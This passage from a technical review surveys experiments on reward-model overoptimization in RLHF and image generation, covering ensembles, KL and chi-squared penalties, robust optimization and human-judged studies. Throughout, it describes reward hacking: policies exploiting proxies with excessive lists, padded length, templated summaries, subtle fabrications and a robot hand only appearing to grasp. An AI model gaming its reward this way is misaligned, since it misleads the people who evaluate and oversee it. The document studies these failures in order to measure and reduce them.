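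Mathematics problems have known answers, so overoptimization can be measured on them without a gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, rises and then falls as n increases. The rise and fall is therefore not just an effect of using one model to judge another.

### Image generators

Developers also optimize image generators against reward models that learned from people's choices between pictures. According to *NormGuard* (2026), optimizing against two popular ones, PickScore and HPS, typically produces flaws such as over-sharpening, distorted colors and unnatural lighting. In *DiT-Air* (2025), the reward model HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images, so the developers stopped training early to limit the damage.

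Some failures are much worse. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) names two common ones: semantic collapse, in which the content of the images becomes unrecognizable, and diversity collapse, in which the images all look alike. *VARD* (2025) reports that earlier methods often collapsed to uniform images of low quality. These methods pass the reward model's gradient back into the image generator, so training follows the changes that raise the score fastest, whereas PPO and best-of-n use only the scores. This may be one reason the damage in images can be so obvious.

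These papers show that strong optimization can ruin images, but they are weaker evidence of how suddenly this happens, because they don't plot quality against KL divergence as Gao and colleagues did. Researchers commonly optimize one preference model and then score the images with others, such as ImageReward. This numerical check is limited because those models were also trained on people's choices between images and may share some of the first model's errors.

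### Runs without a decline

The evidence doesn't support the claim in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), that an eventual fall in quality is "a structural guarantee" when developers optimize a simplified version of what people want. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. A posterior-mean proxy would also simplify what people want, yet optimizing it wouldn't reduce the expected gold reward.

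The most detailed recent test found both outcomes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write short stories. Each policy wrote pairs of stories, a proxy judge picked the better story in each pair, and DPO updated the policy. Some proxy judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters then compared versions of the policies from different points in training. The results are Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning a comparison.

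The gold rating of one policy with 4 billion parameters, trained by a reasoning judge of the same size, peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. Over the same period, its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The gold ratings imply that the peak version would beat the final one about 85 percent of the time. About a quarter of the loss came in the last ten steps, when the gold rating fell from 577 to 501. This drop is weak evidence of a sudden break, because ratings could change a lot between neighboring measurements. Another policy, trained by a judge without any special training, gained 128 points over the same ten steps.

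Two other policies, trained by judges with 8 billion parameters, had their highest gold ratings at step 460, the last step recorded, so they may have needed more training to reach a peak. The test of penalty strength, in which the weakest penalty gave the highest gold rating, may also have ended too early to show a peak. It stopped at step 260, whereas a 4-billion-parameter policy trained by the same kind of judge in the main experiment did not peak until step 420.

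Raychev and colleagues also found some support for the prediction that more capable policies exploit a proxy sooner. With the same reasoning judge, gold ratings peaked near the end of training for policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, at about step 320 for 4 billion, and at about step 130 for 8 billion. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect. But there was only one run per size, and the comparison is in training steps, so the largest policy, which also reached the highest peak, may just have changed more per step. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies simply earned higher gold ratings.

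### The limits of a model as the gold measure

Most of these experiments use a model, called the gold model, to judge quality, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this weakens conclusions about deployed systems. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* explains that this imitates the way human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. The extra size makes the gold model harder to copy, but the two models can still make the same mistakes, because in most of these designs the proxy learns from the gold model's labels.

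Suppose true quality has a variance of 1. The gold model adds an error with a variance of 0.5, which the proxy copies, and the proxy adds another error of its own with the same variance. If true quality and the two errors are independent and normal, responses with a proxy reward of 4 have an average gold reward of 3 but an average true quality of only 2. Comparing the proxy reward with the gold reward therefore reveals only half of the gap between proxy reward and true quality.

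The gold model can also err in the opposite direction. It was trained on ordinary responses, so it may underrate good responses of a new kind from an optimized policy. The gold reward would then fall even though people would see no decline in quality. The gold judge in the story experiment agreed with Reddit voters on 79 percent of pairs of human-written stories, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on stories from a heavily optimized policy.

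Raychev and colleagues found problems in stories that their gold judge rated highly. At the peak of one run, 94 percent of the stories began with the same line. A person who read a dozen of them would notice, but a judge that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect repetition across prompts.

They also had a different model, with 235 billion parameters, compare stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge. The gold ratings implied that policies trained by verdict-only judges should win about 69 percent of comparisons in one setting and 82 percent in another. This model chose them in 17 of 40 comparisons (43 percent) and 25 of 40 (63 percent). The samples are small and the model followed different instructions, but both results are clearly below the implied rates.

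One possible explanation is that the gold judge and the proxies all came from the same family of language models. Raychev and colleagues suggest that when a policy's stories differ greatly from the training examples, judges may revert to the preferences of the models they started as. Gold and proxy would then agree for reasons unrelated to quality. The researchers propose comparing the gold judge with its original version on stories from early and late in training. More agreement on the late stories would support the explanation, though it wouldn't show which stories people prefer.

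## Experiments that try to prevent overoptimization

Yudkowsky and Christiano expected optimization to exploit the flaws in a repaired proxy, just as it had in the original. Researchers have since tested this claim by optimizing policies against repaired proxies and checking whether the gold reward still falls. If it doesn't fall, the repair may have made the proxy more accurate, or it may have kept the policy too close to its starting point to reach the proxy's errors. In the second case, the result is weak evidence about what stronger optimization would do.

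### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same response. If they make different mistakes, a response that one model scores too high will probably get ordinary scores from the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. They then optimized a policy against the average of the five scores, the lowest of the five, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

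Suppose four of the five models give a bad response a score of 0 and the fifth gives it 5, while all five give a good response 0.8. The bad response has the higher average, 1.0. But its lowest score is 0, and its average minus half the variance of its scores is −1, so both cautious rules pick the good response. If all five models had given the bad response a score of 1, every rule would have picked it.

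The experiment followed the 2022 design, using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 7 billion. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter proxies, the gold reward did not decline under either cautious rule up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Under the plain average, it declined when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones.

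Under PPO without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. It is hard to tell how far these policies had moved from π₀, because Coste and colleagues estimated the KL divergence by averaging half the square of log[π(y) / π₀(y)], which is accurate only when the two policies are similar. A log ratio of 10 would count as 50 nats, so the distances are not comparable with those in the 2022 experiment.

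The disagreement between the five reward models suggests why caution helped. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy optimized their plain average, but only about 20 percent when variance was penalized. The policy trained on the average evidently moved toward responses that some of the models scored too highly. Adding more models would probably not remove the rest of the decline, since a fifth model improved results very little over four.

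Ensembles can also require fairly little computing power. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave a single network three output layers, each producing its own score. Under PPO, the gold reward was similar to that from three separate reward models. With an ordinary reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell, as usual.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

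Coste and colleagues trained the reward models in their ensembles on a gold model's labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons for two of their three tasks. To vary how much the members of an ensemble had in common, they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each into five reward models per task. They could then build an ensemble of five reward models that shared the same pretraining or five that didn't.

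All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet more than half the time, two reward models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different responses among the same 16. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, as one would expect if each policy exploits errors specific to its own reward model.

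Reward-model ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining. With the largest reward models, summaries chosen by best-of-n beat the initial policy's 85.3 percent of the time for a single reward model, 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90 percent for an ensemble with different pretraining. Reinforcement learning moved the policies much farther from the initial policy, and the gold reward often fell. For ensembles with different pretraining, it fell only when the members were the smallest size.

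Overoptimization may have seemed almost fully fixed partly because the gold model and the ensembles shared errors, since both were trained on the same human comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, to judge the responses. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as KL divergence grew.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific exploits and found five that the ensembles did not prevent. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Policies trained for good summaries doubled the length of their summaries and copied much more from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

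None of these changes is always bad, since a list is sometimes the best format. But the human comparisons showed no preference for lists, so people probably didn't want a sixfold increase. Length also changed in opposite directions, which suggests that the reward models caused the changes rather than some general tendency of PPO.

These exploits support the claim that repairs get exploited too. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble disagree about borderline cases but can give similar scores to responses very unlike their training data, which are the responses that optimization leads the policy to produce. A penalty on disagreement has no effect when all the models make the same mistake.

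In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about averaging n reward models from independent training runs, and it fits both sets of results. As n grows, the gold reward of the best policy under a KL penalty approaches the value it would have with infinitely many models, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models' errors cancel out in the infinite average, the policy becomes as good as one trained on the gold reward, but if the models share a bias, the policy exploits it however many models are averaged.

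The theorem guarantees little for small ensembles under strong optimization. For rewards between −1 and 1, its bound on the remaining difference includes a factor that can be as large as 7 when the penalty strength β is 1, and about 5 billion when β is 0.1.

### Limits on how far the policy moves

A KL penalty leaves the proxy's errors in place, and Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping. Developers can also impose explicit constraints, an approach that Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) applied to RLHF. For example, a maximum length for summaries would stop a policy from exploiting a preference for long ones, but the policy could still copy sentences from the original post. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights.

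They propose a different measure of distance, based on a definition of a reasonable proxy. A proxy is reasonable if it is positively correlated with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, such as the initial language model. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. By this definition, if a policy's true reward rises 1.0 above the base policy's and then loses half of that gain, the policy is overoptimized, but reward hacking has not occurred.

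Instead of KL divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio π(y) / π₀(y) and not its logarithm:

χ² = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of π(y) / π₀(y), minus 1

Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare exploits much more heavily than KL divergence does. If a policy gives a kind of response once in every 100 tries that the reference policy gives once in a billion, this adds about 0.15 nats to the KL divergence but about 100,000 to χ². The policies in Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tail theorem use exploits of this kind to gain a lot of proxy reward with little KL divergence.

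For a language model that gives one response per prompt, a short argument connects χ² to the true reward. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the base policy's average, and let their correlation be ρ. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus an error with variance 1 − ρ², and this error is uncorrelated with the true reward. Changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), so

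gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy rewards are normally distributed. A policy that raises the proxy reward by 1 standard deviation with as little KL divergence as possible uses 0.5 nats and has a χ² of 1.7, so its true reward must have risen by at least 0.27 standard deviations. Raising the proxy reward by 2 standard deviations takes 2 nats and a χ² of 54, and the formula no longer rules out a fall in true reward. In this example, a developer who relied on the guarantee would stop much too early, at about 0.9 nats, while OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective fell.

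The penalty can still be useful without the guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in RLHF and in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar regulation. The χ² penalty tended to be less sensitive to its strength than the KL penalty and often led to a higher true reward. Penalties also worked better when they compared the situations that two policies reached, not just the actions the policies chose in a given situation. A small difference in actions can lead to very different situations, as when one unusual turn puts a car on a completely different road.

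### Choosing how strongly to optimize

A developer using best-of-n can reduce the risk of overoptimization by drawing fewer responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) studied how overoptimization grows with the number of responses. If the average true reward has only one turning point, as in Khalaf and colleagues' theorem, a developer who finds a peak can stop looking for a higher one.

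Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a way to look for the peak in gold reward before any training. A developer samples responses from the initial policy, weights each by e^(r/β), where r is its proxy reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, and computes the weighted average of their gold rewards. This average estimates the gold reward of the optimal policy under that penalty, so repeating the calculation for different values of β traces out the whole curve.

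Suppose half of a policy's responses are poor, with proxy and gold rewards of 0, and 49 percent are good, with proxy and gold rewards of 1. The remaining 1 percent are exploits, with a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of −1.

| Penalty strength β | Average gold reward |
|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | −0.05 |

The developer would choose a β of about 0.7. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain in reward, although weak penalties required more. Best-of-n came close to the calculated optimum for n up to 10,000, but PPO fell well short of it, so the method should predict the results of best-of-n more accurately than those of reinforcement learning.

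People or a trusted model would still have to rate the sampled responses. Rare exploits are a more serious problem. If the initial policy produces an exploit once in a million responses, 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss it, but reinforcement learning may make it common. The calculated curve would then keep rising past the point where the real one starts to fall.

### Optimizing for the worst plausible errors

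Robust optimization assumes that the true reward lies within some distance of the proxy and chooses the policy that does best when the errors are as harmful as possible. Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 3, 2.5 and 0, and the errors can add up to at most 1 point. The policy with the best worst-case reward gives each of the first two responses half the time, because the most harmful error would lower the true reward of whichever response the policy gave most often.

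Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that maximizing the worst-case reward is too pessimistic. They instead minimize the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's reward and the best reward available under the same errors. In the example, the resulting policy gives the first response 75 percent of the time and the second 25 percent. If the proxy was right, its average reward is 2.875, compared with 2.75 for the policy with the best worst-case reward. Both are below the 3 that always giving the first response would have earned.

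Wang, Liu and Blanchet turn this idea into a training bonus for responses that score well but that the policy rarely gives. The allowance for errors grows with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. They tested the method with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 85.7 percent of pairs. They used no KL penalty and averaged the results over five random seeds. GRPO in the table is a relative of PPO that compares each response with other responses to the same prompt.

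| Method | Highest gold reward | KL at that point, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| Ensemble, plain average | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 36 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32 |

The regret method's peak gold score was 13 percent higher than GRPO's, but it occurred at a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy. Wang, Liu and Blanchet write that all the methods can deteriorate after moving too far from that policy, so the regret method does not make it safe to optimize indefinitely. A developer would also need a gold measure to stop at the peak, and Wang, Liu and Blanchet used gold scores to choose the method's settings.

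The poor results for ensembles may not contradict those of Coste and colleagues, because the two comparisons differ. Wang, Liu and Blanchet built their ensembles from five small models of other designs rather than five versions of the main proxy. Combining weaker reward models can give a worse proxy than using one good model.

The choice of method mattered more when the proxy was weaker. The methods gave similar results with a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2 percent of pairs, but they differed more with one that agreed on only 73.6 percent, where overoptimization was also more severe.

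### Fresh comparisons in several rounds

Developers can also collect new comparisons between the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model on them, so that judges can correct errors the policy has begun to exploit. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d, the square root of KL divergence, in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold reward, where α and β are again the fitted coefficients of the 2022 formula. The total is

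gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, k rounds of optimization, each with a new reward model, give a gold reward that is β · d · log k higher than a single round over the same total distance d. The α term, which Gao and colleagues associate with regressional Goodhart, does not improve because each new reward model still has noise.

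The formula predicts that k rounds make the peak k times as high and move it to k² times the KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, four rounds would raise the peak from 1.36 to 5.4 and move it from 7.4 to 118 nats. More rounds would raise the peak without limit, which can't be right. Many short rounds would rely on the start of the curve, where the formula is least accurate and where Gao and colleagues expect it to fail.

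The narrower gap between proxy and gold reward in Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment is in the predicted direction, but it does not test the formula. Their best results came from restarting each round from the initial policy, so the distances did not accumulate. They also trained each proxy on more comparisons than the last, which probably changed α and β. The small decline that remained is consistent with the formula, which predicts an eventual decline for any fixed number of rounds, though at a greater distance.

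New comparisons help only if the judge notices what is wrong. If people also like unnecessary lists, collecting more comparisons from them will not remove the lists. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold model labeled the new comparisons, so the labels were correct by definition. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in their survey that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

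### What it cost to remove the decline

Coste and colleagues eliminated the visible decline in gold reward under PPO by combining a cautious ensemble of reward models with a KL penalty. A penalty strength of 0.01 was enough over 3,000 training steps and caused no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, they needed a strength of 0.2, and the gold reward was significantly lower.

It is less clear that the combination would keep working with longer training. At a penalty strength of 0.01, the best possible policy would multiply the relative probability of a response by e¹⁰⁰ for each extra point of reward. The runs probably ended far from that policy, so the penalty may have delayed the decline instead of preventing it. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their policies roughly to convergence at each penalty strength and still found declines with some ensembles.

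The clearest success therefore came from cautious ensembles under best-of-n, which raised the gold reward and showed no decline over the range tested. However, that range ended at 8.4 nats, and best-of-n can choose only from responses that the initial policy already writes. Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, even the strongest methods left some decline by at least one measure of quality. In that setting, Wang, Liu and Blanchet also found that optimizing the worst-case reward gave a peak about a third lower than ordinary PPO's, so stopping ordinary PPO at its peak would have produced a better policy.

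## Experiments with human judges

A model that supplies the gold reward can make the same mistakes as the proxy, so experiments in which people judged the optimized responses are an important check. In two of them, people's preference for the responses rose and then fell, as the gold reward does when a model judges. However, human judgments are noisy, and the existing ones provide little information about the exact shape of the curve.

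### Summaries optimized to different degrees

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarization policies with PPO against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by the original posters. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the reward model's scores into a predicted preference rate, which can be compared directly with the labelers' actual preference rate.

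Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people's preference for them fell below the reward model's prediction and then declined. Eventually, predicted and actual preference were negatively correlated.

Stiennon and colleagues don't give the KL divergence at which the reward model's scores and human preferences diverged. Three of the policies they trained against this reward model ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the initial policy, and the most optimized one reached 250. Their final policies, trained against later reward models, ended at 18 nats for the smaller policy and 14 for the larger, and people preferred their summaries to the human-written ones 61 and 70 percent of the time, respectively. Severe losses in summary quality therefore occurred at higher KL divergences than these, at least with the later reward models.

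OpenAI's post about the same project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that summary quality peaked when the proxy reward roughly matched the 99th percentile for human-written summaries. A developer could check for this level without collecting new human judgments, but one experiment can't show that quality would peak at the same level in other settings.

The reward model was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Some included summaries from optimized policies, but none of those policies was more than 3.2 nats from its starting point. The policy at 250 nats therefore produced text very unlike the training data, which fits the description of extremal Goodhart.

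Its summaries were terrible. In one post, a 28-year-old man asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a profane plea to change some "policy". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent followed almost the same template, in which somebody "stubbornly" does something despite being offered a reasonable compromise, this is "negatively effecting" something else, and the writer begs for help.

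Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the post. The one about the fridge, for example, mentions a landlord who won't repair it. The summaries lost much of their quality but not all of it, even though the policy had moved very far from the initial policy. If a summary has 50 tokens, 250 nats is 5 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 150 times as likely as it was under the initial policy.

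The experiment gives less evidence about how suddenly quality fell. Each point on the graph is a separate policy trained with its own penalty, so a smooth curve through the points doesn't rule out an abrupt drop within a single training run.

Labelers also judged summaries optimized for ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples, a KL divergence of 6.6 nats. Labelers' preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the three reward models tested.

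Optimization can also make the judges' task harder. When labelers compared two summaries from the larger initial policy, they agreed with one another 71 percent of the time, and the larger reward model agreed with them 70 percent of the time. For two summaries from the optimized version of that policy, the figures were 60 and 62 percent. The labelers' agreement with one another fell by at least as much as the reward model's agreement with them, probably because the summaries had become more alike in quality. The reward model's drop therefore doesn't by itself show that optimization made it less accurate.

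### Label noise in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared human feedback with two kinds of simulated feedback in *AlpacaFarm*. For the first kind, they used a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from three OpenAI models with various prompts, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The second kind came from a single GPT-4 prompt. For each of the three kinds of feedback, they trained a reward model on comparisons for 10,000 instructions and optimized a 7-billion-parameter policy against it. The same kind of judge then compared the policy's responses to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

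With human feedback, the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not, even though it agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another. A researcher who relied on that prompt alone would have concluded that best-of-1,024 was much better than PPO. With human feedback, however, PPO won 55 percent of comparisons, best-of-n about 51 percent, and the initial policy 44 percent.

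To find out what made the difference, Dubois and colleagues measured how often a single label disagreed with the majority of three others.

| Source of labels | Disagreement with the majority | Did the win rate fall? |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No |
| 13 simulated annotators | 26% | No |
| People | 35% | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, with a quarter of labels flipped | 43% | Yes |

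They also tried the GPT-4 prompt with random flips, which seemed to produce a decline too. They concluded that random flips cause most of the decline and that differences between annotators add to it.

The amount of noise could explain these results just as well as the kind of noise. If errors are independent, flipping a quarter of GPT-4's labels would raise its disagreement rate from 10 to about 38 percent, well above the 26 percent for the pool without flips. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to compare annotators with different tastes to random flips that produce the same disagreement rate.

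Random flips can mislead a policy even though they favor no particular kind of response, because they greatly reduce how much the reward model can learn from a dataset. A perfectly reliable label carries at most 1 bit of information, and one with a 25 percent chance of being flipped carries at most 0.19 bits. With so little information, the reward model may learn accidental patterns. If only 20 comparisons involve an apology, for instance, chance flips could make the labels prefer the apologetic response in most of them.

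But a decline doesn't require noise, since Gao and colleagues saw one without flipping any labels. Many of their proxies were much smaller than AlpacaFarm's reward models, so limited capacity may have caused the kind of errors that noise caused in AlpacaFarm.

The agreement between the noisy pool and people is also weaker evidence than it looks. Dubois and colleagues tested flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent and chose 25 percent because it was the lowest that produced a decline, so they had tuned the simulation to reproduce the effect. GPT-4 judged the policies trained on its own labels, so the lack of a decline there shows only that GPT-4's ratings didn't fall.

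### Answers from the web

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers with references to web pages. People preferred the answer the reward model scored highest out of 64 (best-of-n) to the initial policy's answer 68 percent of the time. They preferred the answer of a policy trained with reinforcement learning to the initial policy's answer only 58 percent of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have been easier to exploit with reinforcement learning because most of its training comparisons came from the initial policy and best-of-n. Best-of-n also has the advantage of trying many searches and choosing among the answers afterwards.

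They report no decline under best-of-n, but they stopped at 64 samples, or 3.2 nats. AlpacaFarm's best results came at about 16 samples, or 1.8 nats, so the point where decline begins evidently varies between projects.

WebGPT also tested a model judge against human preferences. Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and used it to predict which answers people would prefer. It predicted well for best-of-n, but they did not find it reliable for policies trained with reinforcement learning. The best-of-n result supports the later use of gold models for that method, at least over a short range. The reinforcement-learning result gives some reason to doubt the corresponding curves from model-judged experiments, which extend to much larger KL divergences.

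### A straight line in the square root of KL

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant on human comparisons, updating the reward models and policies about once a week with fresh feedback. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they report a roughly linear relation between reward and the square root of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a result about proxy reward and compare it with the nearly straight proxy curves in their own experiment. The relation doesn't show that people's preference kept rising in the same way.

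Win rates would not rise in a straight line even with a perfect reward model. Suppose the reward rises by 0.5 for each unit of d, the square root of KL divergence. At 4 nats the policy is 1 point above the initial one and should win 73 percent of comparisons with it. At 16 nats it should win 88 percent, and at 36 nats 95 percent. The win rate flattens because it can't exceed 100 percent, so a flattening human preference curve alone doesn't show overoptimization.

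### Whether human data can separate the formulas

The human-judged experiments differ from the model-judged ones mainly in having less precise measurements and fewer curves. With 805 judgments per policy, AlpacaFarm's win rates have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Because their gold labels were inexpensive, Gao and colleagues could draw separate curves for many proxies. Their best-of-n experiment reached 10 nats, compared with 6.6 for Stiennon and colleagues, 5.9 for AlpacaFarm and 3.2 for WebGPT. Stiennon and colleagues reached 250 nats with reinforcement learning, but they used only one reward model.

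Human judgments could in principle distinguish between the two formulas from 2022. The last column below gives the number of judgments needed for the difference between the formulas' predictions to be twice the standard error. These numbers apply if a policy beats the initial one 70 percent of the time at its peak, the Bradley-Terry formula converts gold reward into win rates, and the peak's position and height are already known.

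| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Win rate, best-of-n formula | Win rate, reinforcement-learning formula | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.9% | 68.6% | about 2,800 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 62.7% | about 60 |

Testing policies far past the peak would therefore take far fewer judgments than testing policies near it, which would take thousands. Locating the peak would take additional judgments, and more of them if the gain is small.

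AlpacaFarm's best-of-n results show how hard it is to tell the two formulas apart. They extend to 1,024 samples, where the KL divergence is about 3.2 times its value at 16 samples, but the gain over the initial policy was only about 6 percentage points. If the peak was at 16 samples, the formulas would differ by about 2.4 points at 1,024, little more than one standard error. The win rates are also plotted against proxy reward, whereas the formulas use KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues went far enough past the peak but fitted no formula. Human data so far support a rise and fall in quality but don't favor either formula.

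Large experiments with human judges can be affordable. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to evaluate one policy, or about 30 cents per judgment. At that price, half a million judgments, enough for ten precise curves, would cost about $150,000. Expert judges, or judges who checked every fact, would cost much more.

### When people prefer what only looks right

Even when measured perfectly, human preference is also a proxy. Gao and colleagues point out that labelers may choose responses that only appear to be what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it were grasping a ball, in the project behind *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). On a graph with human preference as the gold measure, such a policy would seem to be improving. A rise in human preference is therefore weaker evidence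 that a policy has succeeded than a fall is that it has failed.

In a summarization project before the one by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered average. For the later project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, trained them closely and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised that agreement from 72 to 77 percent. But a majority vote mainly removes random errors. If all three labelers are impressed by the same superficial feature, their majority choice will favor it more consistently than a single labeler would, and the reward model will learn that preference better.

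Length may be such a feature. In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer response 62 percent of the time, and the average response grew from 278 characters to 570 under best-of-16. Some of the extra text was probably useful, but the win rates can't show how much.

Factual errors are more serious because judges may not notice them. Nakano and colleagues asked for references so that labelers could check answers more easily, but labelers still found subtle fabrications hard to spot. The method also rewarded WebGPT for choosing references that labelers would find convincing, even if those references misrepresented the evidence as a whole. Lambert raises a related concern that the contractors who compare responses may not want the same things as the people who later use the model.

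## Simulated tasks where the true score is known

People and gold models can both misjudge a policy. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the true objective in code, which can score any behavior exactly. This true reward replaces the gold reward, so a sudden fall in it can't be a judge's mistake. Researchers have found such falls, though mostly with proxies they wrote by hand.

### Nine flawed rewards

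For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, the policy controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic task, it tightens, relaxes or keeps social-distancing rules each day for a population modeled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a diabetic patient. The last task is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river.

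Some proxies include the right quantities but weight them incorrectly. Others use a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time, or measure the right quantity in only part of the simulation.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
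| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | – |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | – |
| Glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

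Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the policy's network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. Larger networks got a lower true reward with five of the nine proxies, and with four of these five the true reward dropped abruptly at some network size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions.

The experiments also varied capability in three other ways. In Riverraid, longer training with the smooth-movement proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward. In the pandemic task, more testing for infections, which gives the policy better information, lowered the true reward slightly. But the proxy reward stayed about the same in the last two tasks, so it isn't clear that those policies were optimizing the proxy any harder.

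Whether a policy failed can also depend on whose goals count. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true reward was based on total cost, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Many patients would prefer the treatment that scores worse on this reward. When Laidlaw and colleagues reused the task, they made health the true reward and had the proxy emphasize the cost of insulin. Five failures out of nine therefore doesn't estimate how often proxies fail in practice, especially since Pan and colleagues designed all nine proxies to be flawed.

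### How a traffic policy stopped merging

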